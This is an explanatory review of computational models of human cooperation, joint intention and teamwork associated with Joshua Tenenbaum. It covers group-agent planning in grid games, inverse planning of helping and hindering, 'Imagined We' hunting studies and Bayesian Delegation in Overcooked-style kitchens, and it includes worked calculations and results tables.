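# Joshua Tenenbaum's computational models of cooperation, joint intention and teamwork

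## The problem of acting together and the tools used to model it

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), builds computational models of human thought, including how people cooperate. Two strangers in a kitchen can make a meal together without appointing a leader, and two people who meet in a narrow corridor usually get past each other without speaking. In both cases, neither person can see the other's intentions, and the best move for each depends on what the other is about to do. Tenenbaum and his co-authors model the thinking this requires with programs whose predictions they can check against human behaviour.

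The work centres on two models. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) describes agents that decide whether to cooperate or compete and, when they cooperate, plan as though the pair were one agent. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian Delegation, which lets each member of a team work out which part of a job the others are doing. Max Kleiman-Weiner led the 2016 paper and included it in his doctoral thesis. He wrote it with Tenenbaum and three researchers then at Brown University, Mark Ho, Joseph Austerweil and Michael Littman. Rose Wang and Sarah Wu, both at MIT, share first authorship of the 2020 paper. Tenenbaum co-wrote both papers, as well as *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), an earlier study of how people read social goals from movement. The papers alone do not show which ideas were his and which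 were his colleagues'.

### Joint intention in philosophy and psychology

People can coordinate closely without acting together. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) describes two unsociable people who wash dishes side by side in a cramped kitchen, anticipating and working around each other's movements. Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* makes a similar point about walkers who avoid colliding on a crowded pavement. By that standard, the strangers in the corridor may not be acting together either. Acting together must require something besides smooth movement, and many philosophers have looked for it in joint intention, which Bratman calls "shared intention". This is an intention that several agents hold to do something together, with plans that fit one another.

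Bratman builds joint intention out of ordinary individual intentions. In his 1993 version, as set out in Butterfill's *Joint Action and Development* (2012), two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends that they do so because of both intentions and through sub-plans that mesh, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Two people who each intend to paint the house, one of them yellow and the other blue, do not meet these conditions. The account also implies a readiness to help. If someone intends that she and a companion travel to Boston, and knows that her companion cannot manage the luggage, she has reason to carry some of it, because her companion's journey is part of what she intends. Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient and allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role, so a computational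 model of joint intention could work quite differently.

Psychologists have looked for the beginnings of this ability in infants. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) proposed that human thought differs from that of other apes because humans have "shared intentionality", the ability and the wish to take part in activities with shared goals and coordinated plans. They interpreted the evidence as showing that great apes understand the basics of what others are trying to do but do not form goals jointly with them. In a joint activity, such as when one partner holds a box steady while the other cuts it open, each partner has to represent both roles at once, from what the paper calls a "bird's-eye view".

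Evidence that infants share goals and understand both roles in a joint activity comes from games in which an adult stops playing or swaps roles with them. From about 9 months, infants try to draw back an adult who has stopped playing, for example by handing over an object. From about 14 months, some take the adult's turn themselves. In another experiment, an adult held out a basket for the child to put a toy in, then put the basket in front of the child and kept the toy. Some 12-month-olds, and more 18-month-olds, held out the basket and looked up expectantly. Tomasello and colleagues admit that the evidence for shared goals at 9 months is "less than fully compelling". Infants who take the adult's turn could also just want to keep an enjoyable game going. The basket experiment is better evidence that some infants understand both roles.

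Butterfill argues that the two accounts are hard to combine. Tomasello's group hold that joint action helps children understand other minds. But Bratman's conditions require intentions about other people's intentions, so a child who met them would already have much of the understanding that joint action was meant to explain. Butterfill proposes that early joint action involves shared goals without shared intentions. He does not think this refutes Bratman, since there may be more than one kind of joint action, but it affects how much mind-reading a modeller should build into an agent.

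In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, the philosopher Natalie Gold and the economist Robert Sugden (2006) argue instead that an intention is joint because of the reasoning that leads to it. They object that Bratman's basic conditions are too broad. Suppose that two people contest a resource, and by settled custom one demands all of it while the other backs down. Each intends to do his part, expects the other to do his, and knows that the other intends to. They seem to meet the conditions, though nobody would call this cooperation. Bratman has further requirements that would exclude the case, including some willingness to help if a new problem arises, but Gold and Sugden object that he states these informally and relies on a prior idea of what cooperation is.

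One test case for team reasoning is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without conferring. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. In one experiment that Gold and Sugden cite, 54 of 56 students chose high. Standard game theory cannot explain why, because a player who asks "What should I do?" learns only that the best choice is whichever one the other player picks. In team reasoning, each player instead asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does their own part in it, which here means choosing high.

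The argument holds only if it is common knowledge that each member identifies with the group, that each wants to maximize the same measure of group success, and that one combination of actions is uniquely best. In Sugden's (2003) account, *The logic of team reasoning*, acting as a team member depends on assurance that the others have endorsed the same principle. Strangers seldom start with this assurance. In the corridor, no combination is uniquely best, because passing on the left and passing on the right work equally well for the pair.

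The philosophical dispute is still open. Butterfill's 2025 review finds no generally accepted counterexample to Bratman's account, but it also finds the rival accounts coherent. Team reasoning has a practical attraction for programmers, because ranking combinations of actions and picking out one's own part is already close to a procedure. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors cite Sugden's work, beginning with *Thinking as a Team* (1993), for their idea of a group agent, an imagined single planner that controls every member of the team.

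### Early accounts in artificial intelligence

By 1990, computer scientists were writing formal definitions of joint intention, with the aim of building machines that could work in teams and hold conversations. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with a convoy of two cars. Driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows his way home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises he does not know the way after all, nothing stops him from speeding off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B has recognised the road, and drive on. Such misreadings are possible even when both drivers are considerate.

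Their remedy is the "joint persistent goal". Two agents have one when they mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved and that both want it, and stay committed until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer worth having. A member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible may stop working towards it, but takes on a new goal to let the other know. B therefore has to signal when he recognises the road.

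This explains why teammates talk as much as they do, including small signals such as "ready" and "uh-huh". It applies less well to strangers who cooperate without speaking. Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always eventually reach mutual belief, and they set aside cases in which communication is impossible. They also treat mutual belief as all or nothing. By their own account, suspicion at any level rules out a joint commitment, even if it is only one partner's belief that the other believes them to be suspicious.

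*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) deals with larger jobs that have several layers. In its main example, again set in a kitchen, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make the lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. They need not know the details of each other's dishes, but they cannot both use the same pan at once. In this theory, a group has a collaborative plan when its members mutually believe in a recipe (perhaps an incomplete one), intend that the whole job be done and that their partners succeed in their parts, and have individual or collaborative plans for the parts. Grosz and Kraus offered the theory as a specification for people who design agents, not as something to run directly as a program.

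Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2016) acknowledge these theories as an inspiration. Their main reason for going beyond them is that the theories do not treat uncertainty as probability, which makes it hard to derive quantitative predictions about behaviour. For example, a cook who sees her partner turn towards the sink can think it fairly likely, though not certain, that he is going to wash a plate, and act on that. A logic of belief and mutual belief cannot represent this degree of confidence. Later frameworks for planning under uncertainty could, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that they often required too much computation over long stretches of time and did not explicitly represent goals such as cooperating.

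In *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, a summary of his thesis, Kleiman-Weiner makes a similar complaint about psychology, whose theories of joint intention he considers too imprecise to yield definite predictions. He also writes that the 2016 model is the first to formalise "joint intentionality". That is fair if he means the psychologists' account, but formal definitions of joint intention had already existed for a quarter of a century.

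### The formal tools

The models share a small set of tools, and the corridor will do to illustrate most of them.

A *stochastic game* is a formal model of several agents who act simultaneously at each step, and whose combined actions change the state and determine each agent's reward. A two-agent game consists of the possible states, a starting state, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor example, the state is where both people stand, and each person can step or wait. Each person's reward function subtracts one point per step and adds ten for reaching their door. A stochastic game with only one agent is a *Markov decision problem*.

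A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "if someone is straight ahead, step right nine times in ten and wait one time in ten".

A *Q-value* is the total future reward an agent expects from taking a given action in a given state. For a single agent,

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [U(s′, s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, U is the immediate reward, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Take a walker alone in the corridor, two steps from her door, with γ at 0.9. Stepping now is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 10) = 7.1. Waiting one turn at no cost and then walking is worth 0.9 × 7.1, or about 6.4.

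*Softmax choice* turns these values into behaviour. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where a higher β (beta) means fewer mistakes. If the walker can only step or wait, it steps about 67% of the time when β is 1 and about 94% when β is 4. Allowing for mistakes matters because a model in which people never err would assign zero probability to a single odd step.

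*Level-k reasoning* accounts for the other person's planning. Each level above 0 plans a best response to the level below, which avoids an endless regress of "she thinks that he thinks". A level-0 walker heads for her door as if the corridor were empty. A level-1 walker expects this and goes around her. A level-2 walker expects others to go around, so he walks straight on.

All of these run forwards, from goals to actions. *Inverse planning* runs the other way and infers a goal or intention by asking which one would have made the observed actions sensible. It is an application of Bayes' rule:

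P(intention | actions) ∝ P(actions | intention) × P(intention).

The last term is how likely the intention seemed beforehand. The middle term comes from the policy that an agent with that intention would follow. Suppose a cook who wants to wash a plate steps towards the sink with probability 0.8, and one who wants a tomato from the opposite counter does so with probability 0.2. If both aims seemed equally likely at first, one step towards the sink raises the probability that the cook wants to wash a plate to 80%, and a second step raises it to about 94%. This calculation models theory of mind, the ability to infer the beliefs, goals and intentions behind what others do.

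### Helping and hindering

*Help or Hinder* applied inverse planning to social goals. Adults who watch a short film of moving shapes readily say that one shape is helping or blocking another. Ullman and colleagues asked whether these judgments need a theory of mind or whether simple visual cues could explain them.

Their model has two kinds of agent in a maze. The "Small" agent wants only to reach an object, a flower or a tree. The "Large" agent can want an object too, or it can have a social goal, in which case its reward depends on Small's:

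Large's reward = ρ × (Small's expected reward) − (cost of Large's own action).

Large helps when ρ (rho) is positive and hinders when it is negative. Large uses its model of Small's planning to work out what would raise or lower Small's reward. The definition therefore doesn't mention specific actions such as pushing or blocking, and moving a boulder and stepping out of the way can both count as help. An observer then applies Bayes' rule to both agents' movements to infer their goals jointly, without needing to know Small's goal beforehand.

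Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, each stopped at four points, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip, they chose Large's goal from four options and rated their confidence. The rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and the change in distance to each object, with weights that the researchers fitted to the participants' average judgments. The researchers then measured how well the models' predictions correlated with human judgments.

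| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The overall gap between inverse planning and the cue model is modest, and the cue model did better on simple object goals. But it was worse at telling helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.73 for inverse planning. It also transferred badly to new scenarios: its correlation fell to 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, and to 0.36 in the reverse direction. The researchers also tuned inverse planning somewhat, by choosing parameter ranges that suited the clips. Still, after the full videos, its most likely goal matched people's in 23 of 24 scenarios.

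In one clip where people and the model disagreed, Large pushes Small a single step towards the flower and moves off. People took this as help, but the model did not classify it as help because Small was nearly there already and Large could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help with a goal they think is hopeless, which an agent that cares only about the other's expected reward would never do.

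For the study of teamwork, the larger gap is that the agents in the maze don't plan together. Small has no social goals and treats Large as if it moved at random. Large predicts what Small will do and adjusts to it. The help goes one way, and neither agent considers what the two of them should do together. If two such helpers meet in a corridor with room for one, and each takes the other for a Small agent heading for its own door, both may stand aside and wait.

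## Choosing to cooperate or compete, and planning as one group

A cooperating agent in the 2016 model, unlike the two helpers stuck in the corridor, first works out what the pair should do and then does its own part. The model also covers the choice of whether to cooperate, which the maze agents never faced.

### The grid games

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on small grids that people can play like simple video games. Each of two players steers a coloured circle towards a square of the same colour. On every turn, both players choose at the same time whether to step to an adjacent square or stay put. A player loses one point for attempting a step, even if it fails, and none for waiting. If both try to enter the same square, chance decides who gets it. Players cannot swap places or move into a square where the other is waiting. Reaching a goal earns 10 points and ends the round,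 so both players can earn those points only if they arrive on the same turn.

Some of these games are social dilemmas. In one, the quickest route to the goals runs through the middle of the grid, and longer routes run along the sides. If both players take the sides, both score. If both go for the middle to save a move, they collide and only one gets a reward. In the equivalent payoff table, each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both compete. If only one competes, that player gets 8 and the other gets −1.

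In an ordinary experiment on such a dilemma, players press one of two buttons, each marked with an option. On the grid, no single move means "cooperate", because a step to the left may make way for the other player or block them, depending on where the players stand. The model therefore defines cooperation and competition as two ways of planning, either of which can produce any move.

### The group agent

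In cooperative mode, each player imagines a single planner that controls both circles and maximizes a weighted sum of the two players' rewards:

U_G = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much player 1's reward counts. At 0.5, the planner is impartial. With one planner in charge of every move, the game becomes a single-agent decision problem, and the planner can compute Q-values for pairs of actions:

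Q_G(s, a₁, a₂) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × [U_G(s′, s, a₁, a₂) + γ × max Q_G(s′, a₁′, a₂′)].

It then picks among the pairs by softmax choice, with β set to 4 and γ to 0.9.

A real player controls only one of the two circles. It finds its own policy by adding up, for each of its actions, the probabilities of all the pairs that include that action. Suppose the group policy gives probability 0.7 to "player 1 steps left, player 2 waits", 0.2 to "both step left" and 0.1 to "player 1 waits, player 2 steps left". Player 1 then steps left with probability 0.9, and player 2 waits with probability 0.7.

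The group policy covers every state of the game, including those that follow a collision, so it contains a plan for recovering from mistakes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the meshing sub-plans in Bratman's account, because each player intends both its own move and that the other player make the matching one. They contrast it with models in which each agent cares about the other's reward but plans individually. In Hi-Lo, such an agent still couldn't decide which option to choose, whereas the group agent chooses high for both players.

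### Two plans that are equally good

Adding up the probabilities works well when one joint plan is clearly best, but it fails when there is a tie. In one of the coordination games, the players succeed if they both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. The group policy gives each of these plans a probability of about one half and gives a mismatch almost no probability. But when each player extracts its own part of the policy, the information that the directions must match is lost. Each player's own policy is then a coin toss between the two directions, and two independent coin tosses disagree half the time.

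The model breaks this kind of tie by having players form habits. Players count the joint actions they have taken in each state and add a bonus to the Q-values of the frequent ones, so a pair that happens to go clockwise once becomes more likely to do so again. The habit does not carry over to a new grid.

A different tie arises when one player must go round the other. The player who goes round ends up with 7 points and the one who waits gets 9. At w = 0.5, both plans are worth 8 to the group agent. At w = 0.6, they come apart:

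- Player 2 goes round: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2.
- Player 1 goes round: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.8.

So player 2 goes round. Even this slight favouritism helps the pair coordinate much more often. If we treat the two plans as a single softmax choice with β = 4 and ignore discounting, each player follows the better plan about 83% of the time, and their choices fit together in about 72% of rounds instead of 50%. At w = 0.7, their choices fit together in about 92% of rounds.

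The difficulty is that each player may begin with a different w. If both believe that they deserve priority, both wait. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let each player infer the weight from the history H of earlier rounds, by Bayes' rule:

P(w | H) ∝ P(H | w) × P(w).

Both players start with a weight of 0.5. If player 2 gives way by going around in the first round, a weight above 0.5 best explains that move, so both players now expect player 2 to go around again. The same weight applies in any grid, so a pair could apply what it has learned about who gives way to a new game. The drawback is unfairness, because a player who stubbornly insists on the advantage tends to get it.

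This mechanism borrows from virtual bargaining, the theory that people coordinate silently by working out what they would agree to if they could negotiate. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *Coordination in dynamic interactions by converging on tacitly agreed joint plans*, using a game of 30 rounds. Both players do well if exactly one of them presses a button, but the one who presses gets about 7 points and the other about 3. The players can let the colour of a die decide who presses, or they can take turns. The researchers' model uses the partner's past presses to infer which tacit agreement the partner is following. Fitted to 118 people in the first experiment, it matched 67.0% of their choices, against 61.5% for a simple learner that repeats whatever has earned points. However, on the stricter of two standard measures of fit, the simple learner was the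 best model for 30 people and the agreement model for 24.

The 2016 model does not easily account for turn-taking. Under its rule for w, a player who took the long way round this time becomes more likely to take it next time, but when a pair alternates, the other player takes it next.

### Competing, and reading the partner's mode

In competitive mode, each player maximizes its own reward, assumes that the other does too, and plans by level-k reasoning. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used level 1 and found similar results at higher levels. Competitive players can learn too, by predicting the other player better and by repeating moves that got them to a goal. They may settle into a convention, such as always going clockwise, when it suits both.

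After each round, a player uses inverse planning to infer whether their partner is cooperating or competing. How much the player learns from a round depends on the game. Suppose that in a coordination game, the probability that both players reach their goals is 0.6 if the partner is cooperating and 0.5 if the partner is competing. If the player starts from even odds and both reach their goals, the probability that the partner is cooperating rises only to 55%. In a social dilemma, where competing players would seldom both reach their goals, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.05, and the same outcome would raise the probability of cooperation to 92%.

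A higher-level rule then decides whether the player cooperates or competes in the next round. One candidate is tit-for-tat, where the player cooperates if the partner seemed to cooperate last time. Because this rule responds to inferred intentions, a player can keep cooperating with a partner who took the cooperative route but arrived a step late. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also suggest that players could learn by trial and error whether cooperating or competing earns more reward, but they do not specify which rule produced their predictions. A later model, the Bayesian Reciprocator, uses a more elaborate rule.

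### The experiment

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited pairs of people online and had each pair play one of four grid games for 30 rounds, with about 50 pairs per game. Two were coordination games and two were social dilemmas. Players earned a bonus based on their points. They did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to betray their partner in the last one.

In every game, some pairs settled into cooperation. In the coordination games, most pairs reached their goals together in most rounds, while in the dilemmas low rates of joint success were more common. The researchers compared the full model with two cut-down versions, one that always competed and one that always cooperated. The table shows how strongly each version's predicted rate of joint success correlated with the actual rate across pairs.

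| Game | Full model | Compete only | Cooperate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coordination) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| B (coordination) | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| C (social dilemma) | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| D (social dilemma) | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The full model's figures are less impressive than they look, because the model predicted each round after seeing all of the pair's earlier rounds. A much cruder rule, which predicts that every round will turn out like the one before, would also have a correlation close to 1 across pairs, because its total number of predicted successes over a session can differ from the real total by at most one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no comparison with a rule of this kind.

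The cut-down models offer better evidence. In the dilemmas, neither comes close to the full model, which suggests that people switch between something like the two modes. But in game B, the cooperative mode alone does nearly as well as the full model.

The measure also records only whether both players reached a goal, not which route they took or who gave way, so it does not test the group agent or the weight w directly. A harder test would be to give a pair a new grid and predict from their history who will go round. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they were working on how pairs carry cooperation over to new environments.

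### Whether a shared plan is a commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert would require more of a team than a good joint plan. In her view, people share an intention when they are "jointly committed to espousing a goal as a body". *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) notes in a review of her work that this commitment need not be explicit. But no member can cancel it alone, and each may demand that the others carry on. The 2016 agents have no such commitment. They reconsider after every round whether to cooperate, and under tit-for-tat they stop as soon as their partner seems to have stopped.

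*Imagined We* (Zhao, 2023) cites an experiment in which young children who received their own reward early kept working until their partner had one too. They did so more often than when a partner outside any joint activity merely asked for help. This seems to favour Gilbert, but a group agent would also keep working, because the partner's reward is still part of U_G. To distinguish commitment from joint planning or shared reward, an experiment needs several goals that are about equally good, so that a team can break up without anyone being selfish.

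Tao Gao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied this case with a model named "Imagined We". It takes over the idea of an imagined agent that controls the whole team. The name, as *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) explains, is a reminder that this agent isn't real and that each member may imagine a slightly different version of it. The model takes cooperation for granted. Its members are unsure only about which goal "we" are pursuing, and at each moment they go through three steps:

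1. Draw a goal at random, according to the current probability that each one is the team's goal.
2. Work out how the whole team should pursue that goal, and do one's own part.
3. Watch what everyone did, oneself included, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Suppose three hunters are chasing two stags, A and B, and one hunter starts out thinking the team is equally likely to be after either. If the team's movements are twice as likely when "we" are after A as when "we" are after B, the hunter's probability for A rises to 67%, and after three such steps it reaches 89%. One equally strong step toward B then lowers it only to 80%. The hunters can therefore agree on a target without speaking and stay with it when one of them wavers. The 2016 model breaks ties mainly by learning from one round to the next, whereas Imagined We can break them during a hunt.

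### The hunting studies

*Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which 11 teams of three students played a hunting game. Each student steered a hunter with a game controller and could not talk to the others. The stags were faster than the hunters, and a team earned a point whenever one of its hunters touched a stag. Each team played 60 trials, 20 with one stag, 20 with two and 20 with four.

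The researchers compared the students with teams of Imagined We hunters and teams of "reward-sharing" hunters, which learned by trial and error, with every member of a team receiving the same reward. With a single stag, the two models are identical. As the number of stags grew, the reward-sharing teams scored less and less, while the Imagined We teams' scores stayed about the same. The human teams did best with four stags. After touching a stag, people held on to it longest, followed by Imagined We hunters and then reward-sharing hunters.

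The evidence on whether team members kept to the same target is mixed. With two stags, the Imagined We teams concentrated their touches on one stag the most, followed by people and then the reward-sharing teams. With four stags, the reward-sharing teams concentrated their touches the most, although one would expect the opposite if they had failed for lack of a common target. Tang and colleagues still describe the reward-sharing teams as much less consistent overall.

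They also replaced one person in recordings of the human games with a model hunter. The team's touches were spread across the stags much more like the original human team's when the replacement was an Imagined We hunter than when it was a reward-sharing hunter. But the other hunters and the stags were recorded, so they could not react to the model hunter.

A larger study by the same group, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), dealt with this problem. It had three experiments:

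- In the first, teams of people, Imagined We hunters or reward-sharing hunters chased varying numbers of prey at varying speeds. People and Imagined We hunters kept up a high level of performance throughout, and reward-sharing hunters did not.
- In the second, observers rated how much each hunter had contributed to a catch. They gave high ratings to all members of the human and Imagined We teams, including those far from the prey. This counts against the idea that one skilled hunter was doing all the work.
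- In the third, people hunted live alongside the models. Mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, and people found the experience of teamwork similar. The more reward-sharing hunters a team had, the worse it did on both counts.

Two of the study's demonstration videos show how this happens. In one, an Imagined We hunter chases the same prey as one person, then switches to a different prey just as the second person joins the original chase. After a while, it settles on the same prey as both people. In the other, a reward-sharing hunter keeps chasing a different prey than its two human partners do. One of them eventually gives up on the shared target, and all three end up hunting separately.

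The 2025 study concludes that people cooperate through joint commitment and not merely because they share rewards. Zhao's thesis gives another reason to doubt that shared reward is enough. When each hunter was penalized for its own movements, teams that split the reward evenly stopped catching anything at a fairly low penalty, while hunters that kept more of the reward for themselves went on hunting. Each member of an equal team gained from the others' effort and did best by saving its own. A group agent of the 2016 kind would avoid this problem if the members did the parts it assigned them, because it chooses the whole team's moves and counts everyone's penalties.

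The hunting studies do not settle the objection to the 2016 model, because neither includes a group agent that plans over all the prey at once. They show that a particular way of learning from shared reward is not enough. The comparison is also somewhat uneven. In the 2022 study, the Imagined We hunters used skills learned with a single stag and always pursued one goal at a time, so their focus was partly built in, while the reward-sharing hunters had to learn how to choose among several stags. Imagined We is inspired by Gilbert but leaves out the obligations she considers essential, so a hunter can change target when its probabilities shift without owing anyone an explanation.

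Successful teamwork does not always require rich mental abilities. In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) accept that such abilities may explain much human cooperation, but they stress that cooperative behaviour varies widely and reject the view that joint agency is uniquely human.

People were also more flexible than Imagined We, the model that resembled them most. Tang and colleagues suggest that when two hunters already had a stag under control, the third may have seen no need to join them and gone after another stag. Imagined We cannot represent this, because it always treats the three hunters as one group with one target.

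## Working out which teammate is doing what

Cooks have to divide their work, whereas hunters can all chase one target. One cook should chop the tomato while another fetches a plate, and a moment later both may have to work on the same thing. The 2016 grid games never required such a division of work, but Bayesian Delegation can handle it. Each agent infers from everyone's movements who is working on what, and chooses its own job to fit. Wang and colleagues describe the method in a 2021 journal article, one of several versions of *Too many cooks*. The agents don't need to train together, because they learn about one another entirely while they cook.

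### The kitchen and its recipes

The kitchens are small grids inspired by the video game *Overcooked*. Tomatoes, lettuces and plates sit on counters, alongside fixed knife stations, and a star marks the square where finished dishes go. At each time step, every agent simultaneously moves one square in any of four directions or stays put. An agent that tries to walk into a teammate stays where it is. Agents pick things up by moving into them and carry one object at a time. They cannot hand objects to each other, but one can leave an object on a counter for another to collect. A round ends when the team delivers the finished recipe, or after 100 steps.

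The three kitchens differ only in where the counters are. In the open kitchen, agents can walk between the two sides. In the partly divided kitchen, they have to go through a narrow gap or pass objects across the divider. In the fully divided kitchen, agents can't leave their own side, so the team can finish only by passing objects across.

There are also three recipes. The simplest is a chopped tomato on a plate. The second adds chopped lettuce on a separate plate, and the third, a salad, puts both on the same plate. Each recipe consists of sub-tasks, with conditions for when each can start and when it is done. Every sub-task amounts to bringing two things together, such as a tomato and a knife, a chopped tomato and a plate, or a full plate and the star.

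The recipe only partly determines the order of these sub-tasks. Once the tomato and lettuce are chopped, the cooks can combine them and then plate them, plate the lettuce and add the tomato, or plate the tomato and add the lettuce. Any of these orders works as long as everyone follows the same one. The recipe also doesn't specify who does each sub-task or how.

Wang and colleagues designed the kitchens to pose three coordination problems. Agents should divide the work when they can do sub-tasks separately. They should share a sub-task when that is faster or when neither can do it alone, as when one can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife. They should also keep out of each other's way throughout.

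### From a list of allocations to a move

Every agent runs the same procedure at each step, with no messages and no access to anyone else's plans.

The agent begins by listing the possible task allocations, meaning all the ways to assign each agent a sub-task. With agents A and B and two sub-tasks, "tomato" and "lettuce", there are four: A on tomato and B on lettuce, the reverse, both on tomato, and both on lettuce. Because the list includes shared sub-tasks, the agent can decide whether to split up or work together as part of deciding who does what.

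The agent then gives each allocation a prior probability. Any allocation that includes a sub-task that cannot start yet gets zero, so nobody considers plating a tomato that is still whole. For the rest,

P(allocation) ∝ Σ 1 / V(T, s),

where the sum runs over the sub-tasks T in the allocation and V is the estimated cost of completing T from the current state s, which is roughly the number of steps it will take. A sub-task that costs 5 contributes 0.2, and one that costs 10 contributes 0.1. Quick allocations therefore start out ahead.

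Next, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using what everyone has done:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Π P(actions at t | state at t, allocation).

The product runs over the time steps t. Each factor comes from inverse planning:

P(actions | state, allocation) ∝ Π exp(β × Q(T, s, a)).

This product runs over the agents, and Q is the Q-value of an agent's action a for the sub-task T that the allocation gives it. When an agent makes a good move for chopping lettuce, every allocation in which it is chopping lettuce becomes more probable. When β is near 0, an agent treats its teammates' moves as random. The journal article misprints this limit as infinity, but the preprint by Wang and colleagues is correct.

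Unusually, an agent treats its own moves just like everybody else's when it updates its beliefs. It ignores its private knowledge of what it was trying to do and reasons only from what an outside observer could have seen. In a book chapter on the model, Wang and colleagues cite Sugden's work on team reasoning when they describe this step. It helps keep the agents' beliefs close together, because they all reason from the same public evidence. Their beliefs can still differ slightly because each agent estimates the Q-values separately and the estimates involve some chance. An agent can also drop its own plan if the team's movements as a whole fit another allocation better.

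The agent now picks the most probable allocation, whereas an Imagined We hunter draws a goal at random according to the probabilities. What happens next depends on whether that allocation gives the agent a sub-task of its own:

- **Different sub-tasks.** The agent predicts how each teammate would carry out its job if everyone else stood still, and then plans a best response. This is level-1 reasoning.
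- **A shared sub-task.** The agent simulates a group agent, as in the 2016 model, and does its own part of the joint plan. No one programmed the agents to pass food across a counter, but they do it when it saves time.

For both kinds of planning, the agent simulates possible futures to narrow down the total penalty for each option. Every time step carries a penalty of 1, and moving adds 0.1, so an agent with nothing useful to do is better off standing still.

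When a sub-task is finished or a new one becomes possible, each agent discards its beliefs about who is doing what, sets new prior probabilities and starts gathering evidence again.

### A small example

Suppose A and B face the four allocations above and consider them equally likely, at 0.25 each. Each agent has two possible moves, one towards the tomato and one towards the lettuce. For an agent working on a given sub-task, the right move is better than the wrong one by 2 points of Q-value. With β at 1.3, the value that Wang and colleagues use, an agent makes the right move with probability

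exp(1.3 × 2) / (exp(1.3 × 2) + 1) ≈ 0.93,

and the wrong one with probability 0.07.

A now steps towards the tomato and B towards the lettuce.

| Allocation | Probability of both moves | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|
| A tomato, B lettuce | 0.93 × 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Both on tomato | 0.93 × 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both on lettuce | 0.07 × 0.93 | 0.06 |
| A lettuce, B tomato | 0.07 × 0.07 | 0.005 |

After one step, both agents assign about 87% probability to the same division of labour, and a second step in the same directions raises this to about 99%. The agents learn more slowly when a move could serve several purposes. If B's step had been equally good for either sub-task, it would have given no information about which one B was doing. The two allocations with A on the tomato would then have a probability of about 47% each.

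Something similar happens over a longer stretch in the full kitchens. Wang and colleagues traced the beliefs of two agents making a salad in the partly divided kitchen. At first, both were unsure who should chop the lettuce, but their beliefs came to agree. Later, both gave up on plating the lettuce first and settled on plating the tomato and adding the lettuce to it. They had not agreed beforehand on the order or who would do what.

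### Teams of one kind

Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents:

- The *fixed-beliefs* agent starts with the same prior but never updates it.
- The *uniform-prior* agent updates, but starts by treating all possible allocations as equally likely.
- The *strict-division* agent rules out any allocation that puts two agents on one sub-task.
- The *greedy* agent takes whichever sub-task it can finish soonest and ignores what the others are working on.

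Each team consisted of one type of agent and did 20 runs of each of the nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives averages over all nine. "Completed" is the share of sub-tasks the team finished, and a "shuffle" is a move that undoes the one before, such as stepping right after stepping left.

| Agent | Steps (2 agents) | Completed | Shuffles | Steps (3 agents) | Completed | Shuffles |
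|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 | 96% | 1.6 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 | 92% | 1.6 |
| Uniform prior | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 | 91% | 5.0 |
| Strict division | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 | 67% | 4.9 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 | 62% | 12.0 |

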